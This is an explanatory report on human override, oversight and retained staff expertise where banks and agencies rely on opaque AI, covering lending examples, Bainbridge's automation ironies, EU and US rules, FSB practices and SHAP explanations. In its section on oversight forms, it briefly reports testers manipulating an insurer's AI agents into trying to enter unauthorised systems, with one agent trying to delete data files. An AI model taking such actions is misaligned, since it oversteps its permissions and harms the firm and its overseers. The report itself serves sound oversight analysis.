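# Human override and retained expertise in institutions that rely on AI they cannot fully explain

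## What an institution needs in order to overrule its AI or work without it

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which claims to pay and which benefit applications to investigate. Often the AI is opaque, meaning that nobody on the staff can fully explain how it reached a particular output. Sometimes nobody at the company that sold it can either. Human override is a person's decision to set aside, change or reverse an AI output in a particular case. Retained expertise is the knowledge and skill an institution's staff keep so that they can judge AI outputs and do the work without them. Override depends on retained expertise, because a person who could not have made a decision has little basis for reversing it.

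On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 voluntary practices for firms that adopt AI. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a trade-press account, the risks the FSB identified include opaque decisions, dependence on outside suppliers and deskilling (the loss of a skill through lack of use).

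### Where an AI output enters a loan decision

Suppose a woman applies online to a bank for a loan of 8,000 euros to replace a van. The bank's software collects her stated income, her account history and a file from a credit bureau. A credit-scoring model uses these data to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay, say 7 percent. The bank's managers have set the software to approve applicants below 4 percent, decline those above 10 percent and pass everyone in between to a loan officer. The officer reads the file and the score, then approves, declines or asks for more documents.

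People can step in at several points. A clerk can correct a mistyped income before the model runs. The officer can set the score aside for this applicant, which is an override. The applicant can appeal and have another employee review the decision. Managers can move the cut-offs, which changes the outcome for thousands of applicants, or switch the model off. But if her score had been 12 percent, the software would have declined the loan, and no employee would have seen the file unless she complained.

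Banks differ in how much they leave to the software. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), reports that AI mostly supports human credit decisions, but that banks sometimes automate small retail loans. Some banks that reported having a "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked. These are the banks' own accounts, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) warns against generalising from so small a sample to the whole sector.

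### Why nobody can fully explain some outputs

When developers train a lending model on records of past loans, the training procedure sets the numerical weights that link income, debts and payment history to the score. The developers therefore can't point to a line of code that refused an applicant, as a programmer could with a hand-written rule. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two degrees of the resulting opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow its parts but there are too many to check. It is opaque in principle when no one, developers included, can understand it. They hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

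Credit scoring is often a milder case. The banks in the ECB's sample mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits on the data, and even so Singh and colleagues found that a few banks seemed to lack a full view of how some of their models reached results. Opacity also depends on who is looking. A model that a specialist in the bank's validation team can probe may be a black box to the loan officer who has to act on its score, so an institution can make its AI more opaque simply by losing the specialist. (Validation is an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use.)

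A vendor may decline to reveal a model's training data, variables or weights, leaving the buyer with only scores even when the model is simple. For this reason, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the consultation draft issued in June 2026, separates explainability from transparency. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs, and transparency is the extent to which they receive appropriate information about it. Disclosure ends the secrecy, but someone with all the documents may still be unable to trace how a large model turned one applicant's data into one score.

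Models also change after purchase. If the bank tests a scoring model in March and the vendor replaces it in June, what the staff learned about its errors applies to a model they no longer use. Wood and Rebera note that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may make each version obsolete before anyone can finish a full review of it. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning once it was in use. That rule stops a model from changing by itself, but it doesn't stop a vendor from releasing a new version. The FSB draft therefore advises buyers to ask, before they commit, how much human oversight the provider exercises when it releases updates.

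### Three separate abilities

An institution that relies on opaque AI needs staff who can understand an output well enough to doubt it, override it in an individual case, and run the whole service without the system. Staff who have one of these abilities may lack the others.

Doubting an output requires less knowledge than explaining it. The loan officer needs to know which data the model used, which kinds of applicant it tends to score badly, and roughly what a sensible answer would look like, but she doesn't need to reconstruct the calculation. For example, if an applicant's income stopped for three months and the applicant's file contains a letter about parental leave, the officer has grounds for doubt.

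Where software decides small loans and employees only explain the results afterwards, a loan officer can be certain, with good reason, that a refusal is wrong and still be unable to change it. Officers can also have the power to override the model but no grounds for using it. If a bank puts an override button on every officer's screen but shows only the score beside it and allows four minutes per case, officers have no reason to prefer their own answer to the model's. Wood and Rebera list further ways in which a person with formal control can lack real control. The person may be unable to follow every step, may be too slow, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading, or may show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking.

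Running the service without the system is mostly a problem of scale. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications a day and the system refers 60 of them to officers. At half an hour each, those cases take 30 hours, which is a day's work for four officers working 7.5 hours each. Without the system, officers would have to review all 2,000 applications, which would take 1,000 hours, or about 133 people. Even if the four officers were excellent at doubting and overriding scores, the bank would have to stop most of its lending or find a cruder way to sort applicants.

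Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an organisation that withdraws an AI system may be left with too few skilled staff, without the unwritten know-how it once had, and with less confidence in human judgement. The argument is plausible, but the paper's two cases give it little direct support. Frimpong concedes that no independently verified account shows how Amazon's abandoned hiring tool affected recruiters' judgement. The second case is much better documented. It concerns an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The harm outlasted the system, and so did uncertainty over who was responsible, but the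 case does not show whether officials had also lost the skill of assessing claims.

An institution that judges its AI poorly can still be able to work without it. Many banks in the ECB's sample kept older lending tools alongside the new models, at least for a time. A bank can return to a working older tool even if its officers cannot tell a good AI score from a bad one. Having that tool also makes it easier to reject a new model. The FSB draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found in testing that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model. The bank was able to postpone the new model, and did so, because the old one still worked.

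### What the abilities require

All three abilities draw on the same kinds of resource, in very different amounts. For the lending bank they look roughly like this:

| | To doubt a score | To override it in one case | To run lending without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The input data and the model's known weak spots | Facts about the applicant that the model lacked | Complete files and written lending criteria |
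| Authority | Permission to question the score | Power to change the outcome | A named manager who may switch the model off |
| Time | Minutes with the file before the decision takes effect | Time to obtain missing evidence | Deadlines that allow for slower work |
| Skill | A sense of what a sound answer looks like | Judgement of a single hard case | Judgement of every kind of case, start to finish |
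| People | A trained reviewer for the scores in question | Enough reviewers for the referred cases | Enough staff for the full volume |
| Data and tools | A screen that shows the inputs | Software that accepts a changed decision | Records and credit-bureau access that work with the model off |

A surplus in one row of the table does not make up for a gap in another. A hundred experienced loan officers cannot lend without the vendor's platform if it is their only source of credit-bureau data. A manager with full authority to stop the model cannot use that authority responsibly if nobody has worked out what happens next. In fraud detection, the ECB found that few of the banks had explicit fallback procedures for continuing the service if the AI failed. The banks relied instead on their general controls for model risk.

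The FSB draft calls oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The table leaves out incentive. An officer who must write a page of reasons for each override, but nothing for each acceptance, will learn to accept. The draft suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and recording overrides so that the institution can study the pattern.

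### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight includes every way people monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Three terms recur in the literature. In *human-in-the-loop* oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In *human-on-the-loop* oversight, the system runs on its own while a person watches and steps in periodically or when something looks wrong. In *human-in-command* oversight, people decide how much autonomy the system has, set its limits and manage its overall effects.

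In the lending example, the officer who handles referred cases is in the loop, an employee who samples the automatic approvals each week is on the loop, and the managers who set the cut-offs are in command. In the FSB draft, human-in-command oversight is meant mainly for highly autonomous systems such as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. According to DIGIT, one of the draft's case studies concerns a large life insurer whose testers found they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Approving single outputs is a poor defence against such actions because the intermediate steps cause the damage.

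Definitions of the first form differ on whether a person must approve decisions or only be able to intervene. The FSB draft requires human approval of every decision, while *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to trustworthy AI, requires only that a person be able to intervene in every decision. A bank could meet the second definition with an officer who never opens a file. Meeting either definition does not ensure that the officer would know what to do after opening one.

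### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why that person might not know is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks where engineers had automated routine control. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

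Operators need regular practice to be able to take over from an automatic controller. An experienced operator can change a plant's output in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controller may have become a novice again. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. That requires more skill than average, but automation has removed the daily work that would have maintained it.

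Bainbridge extended the point from manual skill to knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks current knowledge of what the plant is doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator answering an alarm doesn't have time to do so.

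Monitoring the machine is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps less than managers expect, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the institution installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the person, and then asked the person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether a result seems acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear whose answer to accept.

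Bainbridge's paper is a short argument supported by examples and a handful of earlier studies, so later evidence is needed to show how fast particular skills fade. Some of the argument also doesn't apply to lending. A loan officer's hesitation does not make a process unstable, as a plant operator's can, and the officer usually has minutes or days to decide where a pilot has seconds. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But loan officers get worse feedback than the operators she described, who quickly saw the effects of their actions. A borrower may take a year or more to default, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An officer who sees only the referred cases also has no ordinary applications to compare the hard ones with.

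Written procedures help only partly, because no manual can cover every event. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the human factors profession, arguing that its specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their solutions would function without it.

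Bainbridge wrote that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Similarly, the FSB draft says that if other controls cannot contain the risk of an opaque AI, a firm should consider a more explainable model, or no AI at all, even if the alternative performs worse. To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge proposed that they run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Loan officers could do something similar by deciding a share of ordinary applications before they see the score. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

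## What laws and supervisory guidance require

None of the main EU or US texts on AI in lending requires staff to practise deciding without the model, a kind of practice Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. The texts contain a good deal about understanding a model and overriding it in a single case, but little about running the service without it. The US texts have contained even less about this since April 2026.

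The texts also differ in legal force. Under binding law, such as the EU's AI Act, a court or a supervisor (a public authority that checks whether institutions meet their obligations) can penalise a breach. Supervisory guidance describes what the supervisor considers sound practice, and the consequences of ignoring it vary by country. Firms can choose whether to adopt voluntary practices, such as the FSB's twelve.

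| Text | Status | Understand the output | Override one case | Work without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding; credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes, a person must be able to | Only a means of stopping the system |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding now | Indirectly, through the right to an explanation | Yes, if the person affected asks | No |
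| EU Capital Requirements Regulation, Articles 172 and 174 | Binding now on banks that use their own credit models to calculate capital | Yes | Yes, with records | No |
| US guidance SR 11-7 | Guidance, 2011 to April 2026 | Yes, in-house as far as possible | Yes, with analysis of overrides | Contingency plan for vendor models |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Guidance since April 2026, not enforceable | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
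| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | Yes, or other controls instead | Yes | Exit strategy for important vendor AI |

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to uses that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists such uses, including scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The credit entry exempts AI used to detect financial fraud, where the ECB found that few banks had explicit fallback procedures.

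Articles 14 and 26 divide oversight between the company that supplies a system and the institution that uses it. Article 14 is a rule about design. The supplier must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
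- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires an institution that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The institution must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. An institution that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

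Together the two articles cover the first two of the three abilities fairly well. But they only require that someone be *able* to override the model, not that anyone review each case. The bank could still automatically decline an applicant with a score of 12 percent, provided that the people assigned to oversee the model could step in. Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is the only use for which Article 14 requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. Two people must do so, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

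The third ability, carrying on the work without the system, is mostly missing from the law. Article 14 provides for a stop button that brings the system to a safe halt, but doesn't require an institution to be able to work without it. A bank with four loan officers and 2,000 applications a day could comply fully and still have no way to lend the morning after it stopped the system. For financial firms, a separate EU law on digital resilience fills part of this gap by requiring exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions.

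These duties do not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and defers the duties for credit assessment, among other uses. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. The later date matters to hospitals because many medical devices contain such AI.

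The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. Public authorities, however, must bring their older systems into compliance by August 2030. A private bank that buys a scoring model before the duties begin and does not significantly change its design may therefore have none of these duties for that model.

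### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

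Whether the rule applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". If a loan officer clicks "decline" on every file that the model marks for refusal, a person has taken part only in form. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means that the person reviewing the decision has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. An officer who has four minutes for a file and sees only the model's score would probably not meet that standard.

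The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the article's scope on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

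The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score was produced. The bureau, which did know, would owe her nothing under Article 22. The ruling closes that gap, though it leaves open how much reliance counts as strong. A lender that can show its officers often depart from the score has a better argument that people make its decisions. The ruling therefore gives lenders and credit bureaus a reason to care whether overrides happen in practice.

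In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be sufficient. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can do this even with an opaque model, since an analyst can vary the inputs and observe how the score changes. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

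Article 22 of the GDPR helps individual applicants who know about it and complain after a decision. It doesn't require a bank to review refusals that nobody contests, or to keep enough staff to decide without the model.

### Human judgement in bank capital rules

The most exact rules on override come from an older law, the 2013 Capital Requirements Regulation, which sets how much capital EU banks must hold against losses. Some banks have their supervisor's permission to calculate part of this amount with their own models, which sort borrowers into grades or pools by risk. Articles 172 and 174 govern this sorting, whether or not the model is called AI.

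Under Article 174, a bank that uses a statistical model must complement it with human judgement and oversight. Staff review the model's assignments, look for errors that stem from its weaknesses, and take account of relevant information that the model left out, such as the letter about parental leave in the van loan. The bank must also document how it combines judgement with model results.

Article 172 requires the bank to document in advance when a person may override the model's inputs or outputs, and who may approve it. The bank must record each override and the person responsible. Later it must analyse how the overridden loans performed, including a breakdown by the person who made the override, which will show whether an officer habitually upgrades borrowers who then default.

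Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR has anything like this last step. They ensure that someone can override the AI, but don't address whether the overrides are any good. The capital rules, however, have the narrower purpose of protecting the bank's solvency, so they cover an unfair refusal only if it distorts the estimate of risk. They also don't apply to lenders that calculate capital by the standard method, or to lenders that aren't banks. And a record of how overrides turned out covers only loans that the bank made, since rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

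### What the US guidance dropped

For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued on 4 April 2011 as guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the revision reflects supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. The new text is much shorter. On models that a bank buys from a vendor, the two compare as follows:

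| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Banks should have a process for choosing vendor models | Not mentioned |
| Evidence from the vendor | Banks should require evidence on design and intended use; vendors should supply test results and state limitations | Banks may not receive code, data or method; no list of what to ask for |
| Vendor's duties after the sale | Vendors should monitor performance, tell clients the results and update the model | Not mentioned |
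| Validation | Banks validate their own use, relying more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks if the code is closed | Inside or outside parties validate; banks develop an understanding of design, data and performance |
| Development data | Banks should judge whether the data represent their own situation | Banks should understand the data |
| Customisation | Document and justify | Document, justify and evaluate |
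| Monitoring | Ongoing, using the bank's own outcomes | Ongoing, with analysis of outcomes |
| In-house knowledge | Keep as much as possible, in case the contract ends or the vendor closes | Not mentioned |
| Contingency | Have a plan for when the model is unavailable or unsupported | Not mentioned |

The last two rows matter most for retained expertise, and the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, drops both expectations. Its vendor section still counts understanding a vendor's model as sound practice, but it omits the reason SR 11-7 gave for keeping that knowledge in-house, which was that the vendor might one day be gone. Without that reason, a bank can meet the remaining expectation with a consultant's validation report.

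The new guidance also weakened related passages. SR 11-7 expected a bank that hired outsiders for model risk work to designate an employee who could understand and evaluate the results, and to have a plan in case the outsiders became unavailable. The new guidance calls for "proper oversight" of such work and clear roles. The Federal Reserve still links documentation to continuity, but more weakly, saying that it can help keep operations going.

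SR 26-2 also drops the 2011 text's guidance on overrides. It discusses adjustments to a model's output in general but does not contain the word "override". The 2011 text said that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. It told banks to examine the reasons and track how the overridden cases turned out, and it treated a high override rate as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. This was close to the EU's Article 172.

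SR 26-2 also carries less weight than SR 11-7, though both are guidance rather than law. The Federal Reserve now says that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices, so they need to find a more serious failing than a missing plan. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

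The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or AI agents. A footnote calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to find suitable controls within their own risk management. For the van loan, the guidance would therefore cover a conventional scoring model but not a language model used to read the applicant's documents and summarise them for the officer, although that part of the decision may be harder to check.

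The effect on practice is uncertain. Large banks built departments around SR 11-7 and have little reason to close them right away. The agencies' separate 2023 guidance on third-party suppliers still addresses contingency planning and the end of contracts. But it covers suppliers of every kind, and a bank can have a clear plan for changing vendors without employing anyone who could judge the replacement. The agencies did not explain why they dropped the two expectations, in either the cover letter or the guidance.

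### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed a broader scope in the guidelines on AI risk management that it put out for consultation in November 2025. They would cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. The rating would determine how much testing, explanation and human oversight the use needs. The authority proposed a twelve-month transition period.

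Singapore's guidelines are not law, but they carry more weight than SR 26-2. An institution commits no offence by departing from them, but the authority may consider how well it follows them when assessing its risk. The FSB draft describes a companion project, MindForge, in which the authority brought together banks, insurers and technology firms. In March 2026 the group published a toolkit to help institutions manage AI risk in practice.

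### The FSB's sound practices

The FSB's text has the widest reach but the least legal force. It addresses financial institutions of all types in every country, and the FSB calls the draft version a "menu". Of the twelve practices in the final report, DIGIT counts four about governing AI across the organisation and eight about managing a particular system from selection to retirement. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, predicts that the text will still influence how supervisors work because it gathers expectations that major regulators already share.

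Four of the practices bear on the three abilities. Under the practice on organisational adaptability, firms should maintain AI expertise at every level, from basic training for all staff to specialists who can validate and audit models. Under the one on explainability, they should know how explainable their AI is. A separate practice covers human oversight. The practice on third parties comes closest to the third ability. Under the June draft, firms should develop exit strategies for vendor AI in important, high-risk uses. These may include a second vendor or "the ability to continue providing a given AI-enabled service manually". Because of the word "may", a firm is free to choose the second vendor and never test whether its staff could do the work.

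The most useful part of the draft for an institution examining itself is its test of meaningful oversight, which is whether overseers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. To build ability, the FSB would have firms train overseers for the stage of the system's life they are responsible for and enable them to assess its outputs. To establish authority, firms would record in writing who is responsible at each stage. To provide incentive, the draft calls for rewarding careful review and for assigning monitoring after launch to staff who did not help design the system, because designers have a stake in its success.

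This test differs from Article 26 of the AI Act and from SR 26-2 because it includes incentives. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, but not a reason to use them. Under SR 11-7, a challenge to a model depended on incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 replaced that list with expertise, independence and standing. Independence removes the incentive to defend one's own model, but it does not change the incentives of a loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed.

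The draft is weaker on how firms can show that human oversight works. It says firms should assess whether their overseers are effective and, for AI agents, investigate staff who approve everything. It doesn't specify what approval rate should cause alarm. Such a threshold would be hard to set, because an officer who accepts 99 percent of a very good model's outputs may be doing the job properly.

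The FSB tightened its text on AI agents between June and October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final version calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The June draft had already suggested approval for high-risk steps and for payments above a set value, so the final version changes the emphasis and is more precise. DIGIT also reports additions on documentation, transparency and third-party risk.

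The draft had suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this suggestion and, as Reuters reports, now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager can rely on a new employee to share a lot of common sense, such as not deleting a file to make an error message go away. With an agent, the manager has to state such limits and check that the agent follows them.

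### Why institutions have these duties

Accountability is the justification financial regulators give most often. The FSB draft holds that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, and it notes that banks answer for AI they did not build. If a bank could blame the vendor and the vendor could blame the bank's settings, nobody would have a reason to prevent harm. Accountability is a reason for managers to understand an AI system, because they can't sensibly answer for one whose limits they don't know. It is a weaker reason for humans to approve every decision, because a manager can answer for an automatic process as a factory manager answers for a production line. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Bank of England and FSB executives considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

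Continuity is a separate concern. Customers need their loans, payments and insurance claims processed even on the day a vendor fails, and other firms may depend on the same service. SR 11-7 called for in-house knowledge for this reason. The need for continuity justifies keeping spare staff and older tools and rehearsing for outages, but it has little to do with whether an officer may change one applicant's score.

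The GDPR is meant to protect the person affected. Someone whom a machine has refused should be able to put their case to a human who can change the result. The practical reason is that the applicant often knows something the model doesn't. The moral reason is that many people think it wrong for an institution to settle something important about them without anyone considering it. For this purpose, the reviewer needs real power and some grasp of the reasons, but doesn't need to be able to process the other 1,999 applications.

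Each ground therefore leads mainly to one of the three abilities, which helps to explain the pattern in the law. Legislators who wanted to protect individuals wrote rules about override. Bank supervisors who wanted to prevent losses from bad models wrote rules about understanding. Continuity is mostly covered by general rules on suppliers and outages, which were written more with failed data centres in mind than forgotten skills. An institution could comply with all these rules even if no one on its staff remembered how to assess a loan.

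### The case against prescriptive rules

Financial firms mostly accept the aims but object to detailed rules. In a July 2026 comment letter, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the FSB's work and argued for practices that are based on principles and proportionate to risk, and that do not become prescriptive rules.

There are good reasons for that position. A model that suggests which customers to call does not need the same controls as one that refuses mortgages, and applying the mortgage model's rules to both would waste effort. Technology also changes faster than rules do, and SR 11-7 predates almost everything that banks now call AI. Detailed rules can also produce the empty oversight that the FSB warns about. If a law required a person to approve every small loan, the cheapest way to comply would be to hire people to approve loans without reviewing them.

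Some critics think the EU has already made this mistake. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo also argues that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and only delayed those requirements. On this view, a bank will face the same burden in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026.

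The argument from proportion justifies a shorter contingency plan for a small bank than for a large one, but it doesn't excuse a large bank from planning for the loss of a model on which its lending depends. SR 11-7 called for such a plan in a single sentence, without prescribing its form. The effect of principles also depends on what supervisors can do when firms ignore them. Singapore's supervisor can take account of a firm's failure to follow its guidelines, whereas American examiners can no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from theirs. That difference matters especially for retained expertise, because keeping it costs money every year and its absence may not be noticed until the system fails.

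## What a reviewer can learn about an output that cannot be fully explained

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a credit model should be able to interpret its output correctly. A loan officer may have only a score and a few lines of explanation generated afterward by separate software. The explanation can help her find the part of the file that is worth checking, but it is much less useful as evidence that the score is right. In experiments, explanations have mostly made people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

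### What reviewers see

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describe three common ways to explain a single output of a model that is too complex to follow:

- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the score among the inputs, so that the officer sees how many points income or debt contributed.
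- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters the applicant's data slightly, records how the score responds and fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model shows which inputs matter most for applicants like this one.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome, for example that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's debt had been 15 percent lower.

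A counterfactual is useful to the applicant because it shows her what would have to change. It resembles what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. It is less useful to the officer, who needs to know whether the model's decision boundary is in the right place, not just how close the applicant came to it.

Validators also use explanations of how a model behaves across all applicants, which can reveal, for example, that it relies heavily on postcodes. A 2024 UK survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that SHAP and general measures of each input's importance were the methods financial firms used most.

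### A Shapley attribution worked by hand

SHAP builds on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Suppose a credit model uses only an applicant's income and debt. Without either input, it predicts the average default risk of 10 percent. Given only one applicant's low income, it predicts 14 percent, and given only her high debt, 18 percent. Given both, it predicts 30 percent. SHAP has to divide the 20-point increase over the average between income and debt.

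The difficulty is that each input's contribution depends on which one the model receives first. Shapley's solution is to take the average over every possible order:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 4 points (10 to 14) | 16 points (14 to 30) |
| Debt first, then income | 12 points (18 to 30) | 8 points (10 to 18) |
| Average | 8 points | 12 points |

The officer's screen would then show a starting point of 10 percent, plus 8 points for income and 12 for debt.

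Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, so for larger models the software usually uses shortcuts or estimates the average from a sample. It also needs a way to represent a missing input, because most models won't run with a blank field. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other applicants. If two inputs tend to rise together, as income and mortgage size do, this creates applicants who would be very rare in reality, such as someone on a very low wage with an enormous mortgage. The explanation then depends partly on the model's outputs for these imaginary applicants. The FSB draft warns of this weakness when inputs are correlated.

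### What the attribution leaves out

Suppose the officer discovers that a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, which is in fact ordinary. The officer should correct the figure and run the model again. The model estimates an 18 percent risk from her debt alone, so the corrected score would be close to 18. Subtracting the 8 points for income from the original score would give 22 percent, which is too high because the 8 points are an average that includes a case in which the applicant has no unusual debt.

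The attribution also doesn't show what causes defaults. Debt adds 12 points because, in the bank's past records, people with high debts defaulted more often. The debts may have made them default, or illness may have caused both the debts and the defaults. If illness caused both, helping an applicant pay off a loan would improve her score but barely change her actual risk of default.

The screen also doesn't show the officer whether 30 percent is a good estimate. The points would add up to 20 however bad the model was. If the bank had trained the model on records that confused two kinds of debt, the screen would look just as orderly. To check the estimate, someone has to compare the model's past predictions with how borrowers repaid.

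### The limits in the BIS paper

These gaps would remain even if the software described the model perfectly, which it often does not. The first limitation Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list is inaccuracy, meaning that an explanation may not match how the model reached its decision. LIME, for instance, approximates a complicated model with a simple one, which may fit badly for the applicant in question.

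Explanations can also be unstable, changing drastically after a small change in the data. If another 10 euros of monthly income changes the main reason from debt to length of employment, while the score barely moves, the officer has little reason to trust either explanation. A validator can test for this by making small changes like this to a few hundred old files. Explanations may also fail to generalise, so an officer who has seen debt named as the main reason in 20 refusals can't assume that the model treats debt the same way in the next one.

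There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. If SHAP attributes a decision to income and LIME attributes it to debt, a reviewer cannot check which is right. The FSB draft advises firms to combine two or more methods where appropriate. Disagreement between the methods is a useful warning, but agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both may have tested the model on the same kind of unrealistic applicant.

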